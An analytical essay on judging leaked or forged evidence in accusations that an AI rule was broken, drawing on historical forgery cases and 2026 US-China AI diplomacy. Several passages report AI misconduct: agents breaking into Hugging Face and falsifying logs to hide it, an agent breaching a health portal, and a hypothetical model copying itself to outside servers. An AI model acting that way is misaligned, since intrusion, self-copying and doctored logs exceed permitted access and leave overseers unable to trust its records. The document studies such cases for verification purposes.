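# Forged leaks and AI-generated documents in accusations that an AI rule was broken

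## What a leaked document can and cannot prove

An AI red line is an agreed or proposed rule that forbids a specific AI behaviour or use. Proposals include bans on AI systems that launch nuclear weapons without a human decision and on systems that copy themselves to other computers without permission. A breach allegation is a claim to the public, a regulator or an international body that a named state or company broke such a rule. The evidence will often be leaked files or an anonymous insider's account, because most people who know what an AI laboratory has trained work there. Either can be fake, so a government may punish a party that broke no rule because it believed a fabricated leak, or overlook a real violation because it dismissed a genuine one.

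Suppose two documents appear on a file-sharing site. The anonymous person who posted them claims to work at a large AI laboratory in a country that has accepted a ban on training self-copying systems. One document is a memo in which the head of research approves a training run. The other is a test report, according to which the resulting model copied itself to an outside server in 14 of 50 trials. Within a day, a rival government cites both as proof that the laboratory broke the ban.

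An examiner who receives these files has four separate questions to answer.

1. Authorship: did the head of research write the memo, and did the laboratory's own testers write the report?
2. Integrity: did anyone change either document before it appeared online? A single added digit turns 4 successful copies into 14.
3. Truth: did the events in the report happen? The testers may have used faulty software that counted failed copies as successes.
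4. Meaning: do the events amount to what the accuser alleges? The testers may have handed the model the passwords it needed, or the ban may exempt small models that researchers build in a sealed environment in order to study self-copying.

Authorship and integrity are questions of provenance, or where a document came from and who handled it. A good chain of custody, the record of everyone who held the document and what each did to it, can do much to settle both. It cannot establish the document's truth or meaning, which depend on what happened in the laboratory and on the wording of the rule.

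The accusation needs a favourable answer to all four questions, so small doubts about each add up. If the examiner is 90 per cent confident of each answer, given that the earlier ones were favourable, then confidence that the documents support the charge is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent. An unfavourable answer removes the document from the evidence but does not clear the laboratory, which may have trained the forbidden system anyway. Someone who is sure of a rival's guilt but has no proof has a motive to forge some.

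### Forged, altered, selective and mistaken documents

A forgery is a document that someone invented to look as if another person or body had written it. In October 1924, days before a British general election, the *Daily Mail* published a letter in which Grigory Zinoviev, the head of the Communist International in Moscow, appeared to urge British communists towards revolution. Most historians now regard the letter as a forgery, though they have not established for certain who wrote it.

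An altered document is a genuine document whose text or data someone changed before release. In late 2015 James Clapper, then the US Director of National Intelligence, warned that adversaries would often manipulate electronic information instead of just stealing it. CyberScoop recalled his warning in 2017, when a well-documented case came to light. *Tainted Leaks* (Hulcoop, Scott-Railton and colleagues, 2017) examines that case, in which hackers took a report from the email account of the journalist David Satter. Someone edited the report before it appeared online so that Russian anti-corruption campaigners seemed to be receiving foreign money. The researchers, from the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital espionage, could show the changes because Satter gave them the original.

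They also coined the term tainted leak, for a release that mixes altered or forged files with stolen genuine ones. The edited report was part of such a release, which a pro-Russian group called CyberBerkut published on its blog. Finding a sample of the files genuine normally makes the rest more credible, and people who plant fakes in a leak exploit that inference. In a press release from the University of Toronto's Munk School, John Scott-Railton described the method as planting "fakes in a forest of facts". It is just as unsafe to reject the genuine files because one file is proven fake, a difficulty that returned with the Macron leaks of May 2017. Each document that the accusation relies on therefore needs its own check.

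A genuine but selective release contains only authentic, unaltered documents, chosen to mislead. In November 2009 an unknown hacker published more than a thousand emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia, a small fraction of the unit's correspondence. In one, a scientist wrote of a "trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in a set of temperature estimates from tree rings, which had stopped agreeing with thermometer readings after about 1960, but critics took him to be concealing a fall in world temperatures. A British inquiry under Muir Russell found in 2010 that the scientists' honesty was not in doubt, although it criticised their lack of openness. The dispute was about what the emails meant, not who wrote them or whether they had been altered. AI laboratories are open to the same treatment because they test a model many times during development, so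 a leaker can publish the worst result and leave out the repeat test that corrected it.

The last type is a genuine document with false contents, which came from the person or system it is attributed to and was not tampered with on the way out. A manager may exaggerate a result in a memo to win a larger budget. A newer possibility is that the AI system under suspicion wrote the record itself. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents, built with OpenAI models, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. An insider who copied such a log straight off the server would have an authentic record of events that did not happen, and no check of the file's provenance would reveal the problem.

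### Why the evidence sits inside companies

When a document is in doubt, an examiner can sometimes check the thing it describes. Arms control has long relied on such checks. A missile silo is a large, fixed object with one purpose, and a satellite can photograph it without anyone's permission. Treaties call satellites, signals intelligence and seismic sensors "national technical means" because each state owns and runs its own. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. They found ten clauses in which states promised not to interfere with each other's sensors and seven in which they promised not to hide things from those sensors. All seventeen were in treaties between two parties.

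Where satellites were not enough, inspectors could watch physical objects. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States kept thirty inspectors at a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years. They checked every truck leaving the factory for banned SS-20 missiles, and Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Utah in the same way. Anyone who doubted a leaked Soviet memo about secret SS-20 production at Votkinsk could have asked the American inspectors whether they had seen any of the missiles.

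Evidence of AI misconduct, by contrast, consists mostly of files on the servers of the company or its cloud provider: chat messages in which staff discuss or approve a project, training logs that record which data and settings went into a model, and evaluation results that record how the model behaved. Data centres are visible from above, and outsiders can estimate their power use or trace their chips, which is why Andersson Sundén and colleagues want power-grid data, semiconductor export data and cloud traffic patterns to form the first layer of any future monitoring. Such signals may show that a large computation took place, but outsiders can learn little from them about what it produced because, as the same researchers point out, one cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. While a chemical weapons inspector can check whether a substance is present, an AI inspector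 would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which requires access to the model or its test results.

Independent evidence is more likely to exist for forbidden use than for forbidden training. A system that attacks someone leaves traces with the victim, who can report them. According to VOA, Australia reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, so a second party held records independent of the company's. If a laboratory trains a forbidden system and keeps it on its own machines, no victim holds such records.

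To do for an AI company what the Citizen Lab did for Satter, an examiner would need the original files, which the accused company holds. An innocent company may hesitate to open its servers because they also contain trade secrets. If it does hand over what it says is the original memo, and that memo differs from the leaked one, the accuser can reply that the company doctored its own copy. A guilty company can call a genuine leak a fake, since few outsiders can contradict it. Scholars call this advantage the liar's dividend.

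### Rules and forums at the end of 2026

To judge what a leaked document means, an examiner has to compare it with the rule that the accused party supposedly broke. The leading AI powers had no such rule between them at the end of 2026. No worldwide treaty with an AI red line was in force, and no such treaty bound the United States and China to each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues treat an AI treaty as hypothetical and ask only what inspections it would need. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

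European Union law comes closest to a binding international red line. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned a short list of practices in all 27 member states, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which is open to countries outside Europe, requires its parties to consider whether some uses call for a ban but bans none itself. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014, and any protocol they adopt would take effect only six months after twenty states had consented to it. Older treaties still apply to anyone who uses AI to break them, so a state that uses AI to develop a biological weapon violates the 1972 Biological Weapons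 Convention.

The United States and China have an oral understanding. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two leaders wanted a person to take part in any decision to start a "major military operation", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks contains the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report. The same report describes a narrower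 understanding from November 2024, in which Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" with Xi, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) could find no further details.

These gaps would matter even if a leak were undoubtedly authentic. If a real order from either army let software choose targets within an operation that a general had approved, the two sides could still disagree about whether it broke the rule, and there is no agreed public text to settle the question. Centrum.cz asks whether approval of the whole operation would be enough or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike, and the US administration has not explained which it means. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has said how anyone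 would monitor compliance.

An accuser can take a leaked document to the press or to a regulator. The press is the quickest and most open route, since a newspaper doesn't need a legal rule to publish, but journalists cannot force a company to produce its files. Regulators can do more within their jurisdiction. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the EU's AI Act may complain to a national market surveillance authority, and the European Commission can demand documentation from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, provides a channel for the public to report critical safety incidents. A regulator that can demand documents is much better placed than a newsroom to find the original of a leaked memo.

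The UN Security Council is the most prominent forum for accusations between states. Any UN member may bring a dispute to it, and the Council may investigate whether the dispute endangers international peace. However, it would have no AI red line to apply, and the United States and China can each veto a resolution against themselves. Researchers have drafted treaty rules for hearing such accusations, but no state has adopted them.

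The newest option is the US-China channel. After a summit in September 2026, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that Bessent and the Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also run the two countries' trade talks, lead the dialogue. The announcement gave no starting date for the channel. It also did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

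Experts who spoke to VOA expect the channel to handle emergencies. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. He added that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. Chan's example was an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks. The laboratory in the hypothetical case is accused of deciding to train something, not of having an accident or attacking anyone, and it is unclear whether the channel would take up such a complaint.

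## Forged evidence before inspectors and judges, 1952 to 2003

Any forum that hears an accusation that an AI rule was broken may have to decide whether a rival state forged the evidence. Scientists faced that problem in a dispute over germ warfare in Korea, judges in one over a group of islands in the Persian Gulf, and weapons inspectors in one over uranium from Niger.

### The germ-warfare charge in Korea

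In the Korean War of 1950 to 1953, North Korea and China fought an American-led force under the UN flag. On 8 May 1951 North Korea's foreign minister cabled the president of the UN Security Council to accuse the United States of using biological weapons the previous winter. *False Allegations of U.S. Biological Weapons Use during the Korean War* (Leitenberg, 2019) describes how North Korea, China and the Soviet Union began a much larger campaign of accusations in early 1952. They now said that American aircraft were dropping insects, feathers and small animals that carried plague, cholera and other diseases.

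The charge was plausible enough to need an answer. Japan's army had spread plague in Chinese cities during the Second World War, and American officials had later protected the Japanese scientists from prosecution in exchange for their data. The United States also had its own biological weapons programme. According to The Nation's *Bioterrorism Hits Home*, the historians Stephen Endicott and Edward Hagerman documented how the programme developed offensive weapons while the public was told that the arsenal was purely defensive. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited germ warfare, but the United States had signed and not ratified it.

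Chinese and North Korean officials displayed insects reportedly found on snow, at a time of year when few insects are normally active. They took visitors to places where disease had supposedly broken out after air raids, and they published confessions by captured American airmen. Some of the physical evidence looked weak within weeks. In April 1952 the *New York Times* printed the opinions of scientists who had studied photographs from the Chinese press. The scientists identified the insects as harmless and a supposed germ bomb as a container for dropping leaflets.

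However, photographs could not establish what had happened. The US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, denied the charge and asked the International Committee of the Red Cross to investigate, and the World Health Organization offered to help with any epidemic. China and North Korea turned both down. In July 1952 the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for a Red Cross inquiry. No treaty at the time gave inspectors a right to visit, though some later treaties do.

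The accusers preferred investigators who already sympathised with them. A group from the International Association of Democratic Lawyers, which was close to the Soviet Union, toured North Korea in March 1952 and endorsed the charge. The World Peace Council, which also followed the Soviet line, then assembled a commission of six scientists from Britain, Sweden, France, Italy, Brazil and the Soviet Union. Its best-known member was Joseph Needham, a Cambridge biochemist who had worked in China during the Second World War and was writing a history of Chinese science. The commission spent the summer in China and North Korea. In September it concluded, in a report of more than 600 pages, that the United States had used germ weapons against both countries.

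The report's length obscured a gap in its evidence. The scientists saw no attack and collected no specimens when they supposedly fell. Chinese and Korean colleagues presented them with insects, bacterial cultures, autopsy results and witnesses. When journalists asked Needham how he knew that the bacteria came from anything an aircraft had dropped, he conceded that the commission had accepted the Chinese scientists' word. The accusers had therefore controlled the chain of custody from the field to the laboratory. A competent bacteriologist could confirm that a culture contained plague without knowing where it came from.

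The airmen's confessions had a similar weakness, since captors who wanted such statements could have extracted them whether or not the raids took place. More than thirty prisoners confessed, among them Colonel Frank Schwable, the chief of staff of a Marine aircraft wing, who described a bombing plan ordered by the American Joint Chiefs of Staff. After their release in 1953, the men retracted their statements and said they had been isolated, deprived of sleep and threatened with death. Historians who believe the original confessions point out that the men retracted them while their own government was threatening some of them with prosecution. That is a fair reason to be careful with the retractions, but it does not make the confessions more reliable.

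### The Soviet documents of 1998

In January 1998 the Japanese newspaper *Sankei Shimbun* published excerpts from twelve Soviet documents, one from 1952 and the rest from 1953. Weathersby analysed them in *Deceiving the Deceivers* for the Cold War International History Project, a Washington programme that publishes material from former communist archives. Leitenberg (2016) returned to them in *China's False Allegations of the Use of Biological Weapons*, a longer study for the same programme.

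Most of the papers come from an inquiry that Soviet leaders ordered in the weeks after Stalin's death in March 1953. Soviet officials who had served in North Korea wrote explanatory notes about their part. One, who had advised the North Korean security ministry, wrote that the Koreans prepared two false areas of contamination for the visit of Needham's commission, with help from Soviet advisers. According to his note, Soviet officers then set off explosions near the delegation's quarters and arranged false air-raid alarms in Pyongyang to frighten the scientists into leaving quickly. Other notes mention staged burials and a proposal to infect prisoners awaiting execution to obtain samples from their bodies.

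On 2 May 1953 the Soviet leadership approved a message telling Mao Zedong that Moscow had been the victim of false information and that the "accusations against the Americans were fictitious". If the papers are authentic, the accusers' ally concluded within about fifteen months of the campaign's start that they had fabricated the charge, and the public learned of it almost 46 years after the campaign began.

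The twelve documents are harder to authenticate than most archival finds. The Presidential Archive in Moscow did not allow photocopying, so someone copied the texts by hand and later typed them up. Weathersby acknowledged that the typescripts lacked archival file numbers, as well as the seals, stamps and signatures that a photocopy would have preserved. She also could not tell how the copyist had chosen these twelve from the files. The project placed the typed Russian texts in the National Security Archive, a document library at George Washington University, and called for the release of the originals.

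Defenders of the germ-warfare charge have attacked the papers on several grounds. *On the Biological Warfare "Hoax" Thesis* dismisses them as forgeries, while Thomas Powell, in OpEdNews, objects that they lack crucial authentication. Endicott and Hagerman (1998), in *Twelve Newly Released Soviet-era 'Documents'*, argue that even genuine papers would not prove the charge fraudulent, because a reader also needs to know what was going on in the Soviet Union at the time. Stalin's successors were fighting for power, and the inquiry suited Lavrenty Beria, the security chief, because it discredited Semyon Ignatiev, who had held that post under Stalin. Frightened officials might have confessed to a hoax that never happened, in which case their notes would be genuine documents with false contents.

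Weathersby replied mainly that the people, dates and events in the papers match many other sources, and that the texts refer to one another in ways that would have been very hard to invent. The public record gives this some support, since Soviet officials largely stopped pressing the charge in 1953. According to a summary by SSPC, an Indian research group, Leitenberg's 2016 study also reproduces two more documents that authenticate the earlier ones. The study includes a translated memoir by Wu Zhili, the head of the Chinese army's health service in Korea, who called the affair a false alarm. Powell objects that the memoir appeared in an obscure journal years after Wu's death, when he could no longer be questioned about it. But Wu had no part in the Moscow power struggle, so Endicott and Hagerman's explanation for the Soviet notes cannot also explain his memoir.

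CounterPunch (2021) argues for the charge using communications that US intelligence intercepted during the war and the CIA has since released. They show how Chinese and North Korean forces responded to what appeared to be germ attacks. The intercepts count against the idea that every soldier knew the charge was false. They are much weaker evidence that the attacks took place, because a frightened unit would report suspicious insects whether or not an attack had occurred. Wu's memoir suggests an explanation consistent with the intercepts, in which soldiers sincerely raised the alarm and officials kept the accusation going after their own investigators had failed to confirm it.

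East Carolina University notes in an overview of biological weapons allegations that most Western scholars reject the charge and that credible evidence of American use is lacking. This conclusion seems right, though releasing the Moscow originals would make it much firmer. China and North Korea still maintained the charge in 2016, according to an extract from Leitenberg's study on the History News Network. In 2022, Russia brought a similar complaint about laboratories in Ukraine to the Security Council.

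### Qatar v. Bahrain

No court heard the evidence in the Korean case. Four decades later, the International Court of Justice, the UN court in The Hague that decides disputes between states, received forged papers as formal exhibits.

Qatar and Bahrain both claimed the Hawar Islands, which lie close to Qatar's west coast, and Zubarah, a district on the Qatari mainland. In 1939 Britain, which then controlled the foreign affairs of both, awarded the islands to Bahrain. Qatar took the dispute to the International Court of Justice in July 1991. On 30 September 1996 it filed its Memorial, the first full statement of its case, with 81 documents from its ruler's archive. Bahrain later challenged their authenticity. If genuine, the documents would have greatly strengthened Qatar's claim to the islands. In one group of letters, Charles Belgrave, the British adviser to Bahrain's ruler, appeared to admit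 that the islands were Qatar's and to plot with British officials to manufacture evidence. In others, Ottoman officials and neighbouring rulers appeared to recognise Qatar's ownership.

Bahrain's lawyers were puzzled that Qatar had not used such helpful papers in 1939 or in the Saudi mediation of the 1980s. Researchers spent almost nine months searching twelve archives in seven countries for originals, carbon copies and any mention in ledgers or related letters. They found no trace of any of the documents. Bahrain also hired historians without telling them at first that it suspected forgery, which reduced the risk that they would find only what their client hoped for. In a letter to the Court's president on 25 September 1997, the State of Bahrain (1997) declared that all 81 documents were forgeries.

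Much of its case came from comparing the documents with other records:

- Five of the papers were letters to or from people who had died before the date on the page. The supposed author of a letter from 1937 was still alive. He had been ten years old in 1937, he denied writing it, and staff records confirmed that he had joined Belgrave's office only in 1955.
- Twelve papers were addressed to or came from the "Vali of Hasa". A *vali* governed an Ottoman province, and Hasa was not one. British officials had sometimes used the title by mistake, which may have misled the forger.
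- Fourteen letters between senior Ottoman officials were in Arabic, although such officials wrote to each other in Ottoman Turkish.
- Belgrave's supposed letters carried a signature stamp that matched none of the three stamps he had used in thirty years. Bahrain had hundreds of genuine examples for comparison.
- Ten papers bore seals whose own dates were between ten and thirty years later than the letters.

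Other signs of forgery were visible only on the originals. Bahrain asked to see them on 29 May 1997, and Qatar delivered most of them three months later but never found six, including the 1937 letter. Bahrain's forensic examiners found that the torn edges of two letters, dated 1870 and 1873, fitted together, and that a line of Turkish text ran across the backs of both sheets. The text belonged to a promotion certificate for a telegraph official in Constantinople, which someone had torn up to obtain old paper.

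Peter Tytell, an American document examiner on Bahrain's team, was walking in The Hague when he noticed, by chance, decorative wax seal kits in a gift shop window. He bought the kits, made impressions and found that they matched seals on several of the documents, which bore nineteenth-century dates. The English manufacturer confirmed that the designs were its own. Bahrain's letters disagree about whether the firm created them in the early 1980s or in 1990 to 1991, but either date is about a century too late. An expert from the College of Arms, which keeps the official records of English heraldry, also identified a Royal Air Force pilot's badge on a paper dated 1867, although Britain did not found the air force until 1918.

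These were one party's claims in a lawsuit, and Qatar answered some of them. The State of Qatar's *Interim Report on the Question of the Authenticity of the 82 Documents* (1998) covers the original 81 and a map that Qatar had added in its second filing. According to the report, Qatar acquired the papers from fifteen sellers and donors in nine countries between 1989 and 1993, when it was building a national archive. Qatar denied fabricating anything and pointed out that Bahrain had not challenged two of the papers when they were part of an earlier filing in 1992.

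Qatar had ordered a forensic test before it went to court. Walter Koch, a German examiner, inspected a sample of its collection in the early 1990s and found nothing suspicious about the age of the paper and ink. The certificates Qatar produced covered only six of the documents Bahrain later challenged. The test was also poorly suited to detecting the method Bahrain described, because a forger who writes on scraps from old books and certificates can pass any test of the paper's age. Koch did not compare the names, titles and seals with other archives.

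After Bahrain's challenge, Qatar commissioned two new forensic teams, which reached opposite conclusions. Abdul Karim Younis Al-Tarawneh and Abdul-Hamid Naji Irshaid judged all 75 originals they examined to be authentic and attributed them to 57 different writers. Bahrain's examiners had thought a single source probably produced the whole collection. David Crown and Brian Carney examined 79 documents, four of them as photocopies, and found faults in 77. They questioned some of the inks and stamps, and how people with no plausible connection came to use the same sheet of paper.

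Qatar's historians were more sympathetic, but their findings did not show that the documents were authentic. Two Turkish specialists agreed that the 27 papers connected with Ottoman officials could not be official Ottoman documents, though they might be drafts, copies or translations. They added that paper was scarce in the Gulf, so reuse proved nothing. Scarcity could explain why a writer used the back of an old certificate, but it does not explain well why unrelated correspondents used pieces of the same one. A team from the University of Durham found that the contents of nearly all the papers it studied fitted the known history of the region. This is weak evidence of authenticity, because a forger could have drawn on the same history.

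Qatar also suggested that a dealer might have stamped modern seals on genuine old papers to raise their price. The papers would then be altered documents, in the sense used earlier. This could explain the seals from the gift shop, but not the letters addressed to men who had already died.

On 30 September 1998, Qatar announced that it would disregard all 82 documents, two years after filing them and one year after Bahrain challenged them. In December it expressed regret to the International Court of Justice and Bahrain for the inconvenience, but it continued to reject the word "forged". Bahrain had wanted a separate hearing on the forgeries and a commission of experts, which it offered to pay for. The Court's order in *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1999) instead recorded Qatar's decision and barred both sides from relying on the documents in their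 next written arguments. The judges made no finding on whether the documents were authentic or who had made them.

On 16 March 2001, the Court awarded Zubarah to Qatar and the Hawar Islands to Bahrain, the latter because Britain's 1939 decision still bound both states. It imposed no penalty over the documents. Yves Fortier, whom Bahrain had appointed to the bench for this case, thought his colleagues had moved on too easily. In a separate opinion published by the International Court of Justice (2001), he wrote that the documents had "polluted" and "infected" Qatar's whole case, and that some still surfaced indirectly in its later arguments.

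With no ruling, the wider supply of forgeries also went unaddressed. Tytell (2006), in *The Forensic Document Examinations in the Case Concerning Maritime Delimitation*, warned other examiners that the 82 papers were part of a larger group of similar fakes, of unknown size, and that more might turn up in future disputes. He had worked for the winning side on this issue, but two of Qatar's own examiners had also faulted nearly every document they saw.

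The lawyers Michael Reisman and Christina Skinner devote a chapter to the case, which they call "massive forgeries", in *Fraudulent Evidence Before Public International Tribunals*, a book on dishonest evidence in disputes between states. Other chapters cover false witnesses in Nicaragua's case against the United States in the 1980s, suppressed documents in the Corfu Channel dispute between Britain and Albania, and strategic omissions in a case between Tunisia and Libya. Skinner's *Ethical Dilemmas In Inter State Disputes* traces the book's examples back to claims by Americans against Mexico in the late nineteenth century.

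International courts mostly rely on the opposing party to expose such fraud. Reisman and Skinner compare this arrangement to the invisible hand of the market, because each side has a strong incentive to find the other's falsehoods and the judges benefit from the contest. Reisman and Skinner consider it imperfect, partly because one side may have far more money to spend on finding evidence. Bahrain could afford a dozen experts and research on four continents. A poorer state, or a small company accused by a large government, might have had the same suspicions but been unable to prove them.

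### The Niger uranium papers

It took far less expertise to expose the papers behind the claim that Iraq had bought uranium from Niger. They purported to record an agreement from 2000 under which Niger, a West African country with large uranium mines, would sell Iraq 500 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate, a raw material for nuclear weapons. Security Council resolutions barred Iraq from having a nuclear weapons programme, and by late 2002 the United States and Britain were threatening war over the weapons they believed it was hiding.

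Italian military intelligence described the supposed deal to the CIA in reports from October 2001 onwards, about a year before the papers themselves reached Washington. The reports gave the substance of the papers without copies, so American analysts could not check the letterheads, signatures and dates. In October 2002 Rocco Martino, an Italian who traded in information and had once worked with Italy's intelligence service, offered the papers to Elisabetta Burba, a journalist at the magazine *Panorama*. Her editor told her to take copies to the American embassy in Rome, which sent them to Washington. A State Department analyst suspected within days that they were fake. The CIA also received copies that month but did not examine them closely.

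The British government had already asserted in a dossier of September 2002 that Iraq had "sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa". President George W. Bush repeated the assertion in his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003 and attributed it to the British government. He did not mention Niger or the papers.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had teams in Iraq and was best placed to test the papers. It asked the United States for its evidence in December 2002, and American officials handed over the papers in early February 2003, about four months after the embassy had obtained them. CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), a secret memo dated 11 March and since released, confirms that the United States passed the papers on in February and warned the inspectors that it had doubts about them. Although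 the CIA had held the papers for months, the memo wrongly attributed them to an unnamed foreign government. When the US Senate's intelligence committee investigated in 2004, it traced the embassy's copies to the Italian journalist.

IAEA inspectors compared the papers' format, contents and signatures with genuine correspondence from Niger's government, VOA reported at the time. They also questioned officials in Iraq and Niger. Jacques Baute, who led the agency's nuclear team for Iraq, found some of the mistakes with an ordinary web search. One letter, dated October 2000, bore the name and signature of Allele Habibou as foreign minister, though he had left that office in 1989. A stamp on it recorded its arrival in September 2000, the month before it was dated. Another letter, written in the name of Niger's president, referred to his powers under the constitution of 1965, although the country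 had adopted a new one in 1999.

On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director general, told the Security Council that the papers were "not authentic" (Dawn, *ElBaradei debunks proof against Iraq as fake*). He concluded that "these specific allegations are unfounded" and offered to examine any new evidence. *Some Evidence on Iraq Called Fake* (Warrick, 2003) reported that independent experts had also studied the papers. In the memo of 11 March, the CIA's analysts did not dispute the finding.

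The inspectors needed about a month to establish that the papers were forged, and their finding came too late to matter. According to an IAEA press release, ElBaradei told his governing board on 17 March that the United States had advised him the night before to pull his staff out of Baghdad. The invasion began three days later, and governments that had wanted to wait for the inspectors lost their chance to use the finding. The American case against Iraq included many other claims, so the forged papers can't be said to have caused the war.

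Britain did not withdraw its claim. Lord Butler, a former head of the British civil service, led an official review of the intelligence on Iraq's weapons and reported in July 2004. He found that the government had relied on several other sources about a visit by Iraqi officials to Niger in 1999, and that it did not have the forged papers when it made its judgement. He called the statement in the dossier "well-founded". He also distinguished seeking uranium from buying it, and accepted that the evidence of a purchase was inconclusive.

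Exposing the forgeries did not disprove Britain's other intelligence, but outsiders could not assess it because the government had not shared it with the IAEA. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched Iraq's records, interviewed its officials and found no evidence that it had sought uranium abroad after 1991. The British intelligence may therefore have been wrong about what Iraq wanted, even if Butler's review described that intelligence accurately.

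### Outside records and access to the papers

In all three cases the most useful check was comparing the documents with records the forger did not control. A list of former ministers exposed the Niger papers, and office files and the catalogue of a firm that made wax seals exposed the Qatari papers. Such checks could expose a fake without showing who had made it. Neither the ICJ nor the IAEA named a forger, and neither needed to in order to decide what to do with the documents.

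Such comparisons were quick once outsiders had the papers. Bahrain's examiners took less than four weeks with the originals to confirm what their colleagues had suspected from copies, and the IAEA took about as long with the Niger papers. Most of the delay came earlier, while American officials kept the Niger papers to themselves and Qatar looked for its originals. A deadline for the accuser to hand over its evidence may therefore help more than better laboratory analysis.

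Needham's commission endorsed the charge, although its members could examine only what their hosts showed them. They could not choose the sites or compare the specimens with anything from another source. The Soviet papers that later contradicted the commission have been only partly checked. Historians have compared their contents with other sources, but have not been able to compare the typescripts with the originals in Moscow.

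## Stolen files altered before release, 2014 to 2016

The forgers of the Niger and Qatari papers had to invent whole documents, and small mistakes about names, titles and dates exposed them. A hacker who breaks into an email account can avoid most of those mistakes by changing a few lines of a real document, which already has the right names, layout and writing style. The hacker can then publish the altered document among dozens of untouched files that make it look authentic, a method known as a tainted leak.

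Hackers usually copy files and leave the originals in place, so the victim can expose alterations by comparing the released version with the original. The Citizen Lab's study of the journalist David Satter's stolen email is the most detailed public example of such a comparison.

### The edits to David Satter's report

On 5 October 2016 Satter received a fake Google security warning that someone had his password, with a button to change it. A similar email arrived two days later, and this time he clicked the link and typed his password into a fake Google sign-in page. He had temporarily switched off two-factor authentication, which would have required a second proof of identity. Soon afterwards, Google logged a sign-in to his account from an address in Romania. Hulcoop and colleagues found that the fake page was on the same Romanian server, which the attackers had probably set up to download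 the contents of any account they broke into.

CyberBerkut published some of Satter's files on 22 October, fifteen days after the break-in. Several showed no sign of tampering, but one report did. Satter had written it for the National Endowment for Democracy, an American grant-making body, about an investigative reporting project at Radio Liberty, a broadcaster funded by the US government. The researchers compared the published version with Satter's original.

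| Satter's original | CyberBerkut's version | Probable purpose of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Describes a Radio Liberty project | Omits or rewords the mentions of Radio Liberty | To turn one broadcaster's project into a campaign across many news outlets |
| Lists 14 Radio Liberty articles on history, economics and politics | Lists 24 articles; the ten additions mostly concern the wealth of people close to Vladimir Putin, and four are by the opposition politician Alexei Navalny | To make independent reporting on corruption look foreign-funded |
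| Discusses a translator who worked for Radio Liberty | Omits the passage | To remove a detail that did not fit the larger campaign |
| Mentions the risks of writing without a full-time job | Omits the remark | To remove another reference to Radio Liberty, or to make the work look more secretive |
| Gives dates and totals that fit 14 articles | Gives a longer period and higher totals | To accommodate the additions and suggest a more intense campaign |

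Almost all the added articles were real, so a reader who looked one up would have found it and might have taken that as confirmation of the leak. The false claim was that Satter's project had supported the articles.

The altered report also mentioned an article by the journalist Elena Vinogradova that the newspaper *Vedomosti* would supposedly publish on 24 or 25 October, a few days after the leak. If the article existed, the people who altered the report may have learned of it by spying on journalists. However, Hulcoop and colleagues never found a matching article, and they accept that the forgers may have invented it or guessed wrongly.

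Russian state media treated the report as evidence that the CIA was trying to start a "colour revolution", a term for the protest movements that had challenged governments in several former Soviet countries. The news agency RIA Novosti cited "over 20" reports intended to discredit Putin and his circle. That number fits the altered list of 24 articles but not the 14 in the original.

CyberBerkut posted pictures of the pages rather than the file itself, so examiners had no hidden file data to inspect. Without Satter's copy, they would have had little evidence. Navalny was in a worse position than Satter, because the edits damaged his reputation but the stolen report was not his, so he could not have produced the original himself. The owner of a stolen document may be unwilling or legally unable to release it. An AI laboratory would have the same problem if a forger altered files stolen from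 one of its contractors.

Satter had sent the report to the National Endowment for Democracy, so there should be a second copy outside his control. Comparing the two could show whether he doctored his own copy before he gave it to the researchers.

### Who stole and edited the files

The links in the phishing emails sent to Satter went through Tiny.cc, a service that shortens web addresses to ones ending in a six-character code. Hulcoop and colleagues tested the service and found that it issued these codes in sequence. The leftmost character changes first, running from a to z and then from 0 to 9, so bj87iy comes just before cj87iy and 36 places before bk87iy. Links created at about the same time therefore have neighbouring codes.

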